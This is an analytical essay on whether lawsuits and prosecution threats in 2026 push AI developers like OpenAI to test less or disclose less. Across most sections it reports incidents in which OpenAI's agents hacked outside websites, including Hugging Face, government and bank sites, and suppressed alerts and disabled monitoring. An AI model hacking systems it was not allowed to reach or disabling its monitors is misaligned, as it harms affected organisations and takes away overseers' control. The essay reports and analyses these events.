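The German wiki is the best evidence for the theory. Two researchers searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the wiki, a site for programmers. Reuters' *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* reports that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks but kept quiet while its executives dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after that report and said its practices for disclosing misalignment (behaviour that its developers didn't intend)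 "need to expand", according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI later said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI may have sincerely believed this, but a company that decides for itself what to report can usually find such an explanation.

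Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to investigate this kind of activity more widely, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's legal team had discouraged investigation. If the four are right, lawyers at an AI developer objected to looking for a danger, which is the clearest form of defensive ignorance. But the sources are anonymous, and Reuters doesn't report the advisers' reasons. The advisers may have wanted to finish one investigation before starting another.

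OpenAI eventually carried out a wider review. In late September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI has since notified dozens of affected organisations, according to Dickinson Wright. California also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

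### Lawsuits, subpoenas and one criminal inquiry

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General accused them of harming users "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". After the attack, the state also asked a judge to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

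In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating "in any way" to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). After that letter, OpenAI could no longer safely delete those files on a routine schedule. The group argued that the attack showed OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama subpoenaed the company under consumer protection law later that month, and California did so at the end of September. The Federal Trade Commission has been investigating several developers.

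On 16 November California sued OpenAI, claiming that it had misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing was a public nuisance. A few days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. These are civil cases, like the earlier suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

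Two days after California's suit, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She didn't name the other companies, and Claims Journal notes that an investigation doesn't necessarily lead to charges. Florida's separate criminal investigation concerns ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Gizmodo. Arizona's investigation began too late to explain how developers handled the summer's incidents, and Florida's has too little to do with agents.

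### Did candour cost OpenAI?

OpenAI itself told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are company-reported cases and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. But when Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the suit, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

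The state also cited OpenAI's research and public warnings as evidence. Bonta noted that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California argues that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and so could have foreseen this one.

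But saying little would not have kept OpenAI out of court. California accuses the company of "stonewalling" by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also treats OpenAI's failure to notice the attack as proof of bad monitoring. A developer that had counted no incidents would therefore have faced much the same suit over Hugging Face.

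Each extra admission may also add little to what a company has to pay. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for such a company. A court could count many more violations, as one in New Mexico did when it fined Meta. California also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the conduct, but those profits don't depend much on whether the company admitted to eight incidents or 80.

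One part of the complaint could directly discourage thorough testing. California says that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" the safeguards on its models while experimenting with them. But testers often have to remove safeguards, because they learn little about a model's ability to hack if it refuses to try. California mainly objects that OpenAI removed them in an environment that failed to contain the models, and a sensible developer would respond by building a more secure one. A cautious lawyer might instead advise leaving the safeguards on, which would make the test safer but much less informative.

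OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major developer has identified. The complaint has some merit. The suit names only OpenAI, although Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI's incident was far larger, so the difference in treatment doesn't show that Anthropic gained by voluntarily disclosing its three intrusions. Still, a rival's lawyer could reasonably conclude that a company can survive disclosing a small incident early.

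### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.

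Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but wasn't seeking approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies said they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. That is plausible, because the same few organisations evaluate several developers. Nobody quoted by Reuters mentioned lawsuits. But one source said that the information developers consider valuable secrets can overlap with the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk, so redacting a secret can also remove evidence of danger. Outsiders can't tell from the redaction alone whether it hides a secret, evidence of danger or both.

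In one completed review, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building, so it would be hard for anyone to get their working files except through OpenAI.

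The same two groups investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's requests had removed nothing important to their conclusions except confidential information. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, which suggests that evaluators who depend on such invitations can soften a report without being asked.

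Outside evaluators' access has improved since October. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Developers can still decline to renew these contracts, and no American law sets minimum terms for them.

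### Would the threat of prosecution change this?

Someone who expects developers to retreat from testing can argue that they have faced only financial penalties so far. An executive who saw OpenAI's count of 80 incidents make headlines within weeks would be far more cautious if such a count could help send someone to prison. Florida's decision to sue Altman personally makes that easier to imagine. The four people who spoke to Reuters said legal advisers were already resisting a wider investigation when the main threat was civil.

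However, developers can now hardly claim ignorance about hacking, and they kept investigating themselves over the summer, when lawsuits were obviously coming. OpenAI began its monitoring review with METR and Redwood on the day it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The review produced 61 pages on weaknesses in OpenAI's defences, which its opponents would want to read. If OpenAI had been determined not to know about them, it would have found a reason to postpone the review.

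That is good evidence about the summer of 2026, when reporters, senators and rival companies were all watching OpenAI and refusing to look would have been embarrassing. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do under less scrutiny, about a danger that had never made the news, if its lawyers warned that a positive result would complete the prosecution's case.

### Which kind of retreat is likeliest?

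There are few signs that developers are running fewer tests. OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in August to add safety measures, and Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations that month. Caution explains these pauses better than fear of what tests might reveal, because the companies stopped the kind of work in which agents had been reaching outside systems. OpenAI paused training that it needs to make its next product, whereas a developer trying to avoid bad news would cancel evaluations and keep training.

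Less detailed records are more plausible than an end to testing, although nobody has shown that developers are keeping them. Computers log agents' actions automatically, and the attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve the most important logs. Summaries are easier to avoid because someone has to compile them, as somebody at OpenAI had to go through the cases to produce the number 80. Developers' lawyers may become wary of such totals, as many data-breach lawyers are of final reports.

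Narrower testing seems even more likely, partly because it is hard to recognise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. They also reveal little about whether a company's monitors work, and some models can tell that they are being tested. Apollo benefits from this argument because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. A developer that tested only finished models, with their safeguards switched on, could publish a long and truthful account of its tests and still know little about its most dangerous systems.

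Developers already share less than they know. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, OpenAI promised to track and disclose cases of misalignment, and it released reports on six. Any employee can report a case, but OpenAI's safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it, and legal obligations may delay the more complex ones, according to Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment as models bypass safeguards*. OpenAI said the six were not a full account and did not reflect the full severity of what the framework covers. Two months later, under subpoena, it had told California about more than 80 losses of control. The gap is large, though the two counts may use different definitions and OpenAI had announced some other incidents separately.

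OpenAI also fired three safety researchers. Wiblin reports that it gave each of them a different reason, and that the Wall Street Journal traced the firings to an investigation into leaks. OpenAI says there was a serious breach of trust but hasn't explained it. Whatever the real reason, colleagues who find something alarming now have more reason to keep it inside the company.

OpenAI publishes more about its models' misbehaviour than it did in 2025. Public pressure made it more open, but it could become less so if criminal liability depended on what a company knew. The effect would probably appear first in its voluntary reports of misbehaviour, which could become rarer or vaguer, and in system cards, the documents that developers publish about how they tested each new model. A system card that no longer mentioned tests with the safeguards removed would be an early warning.
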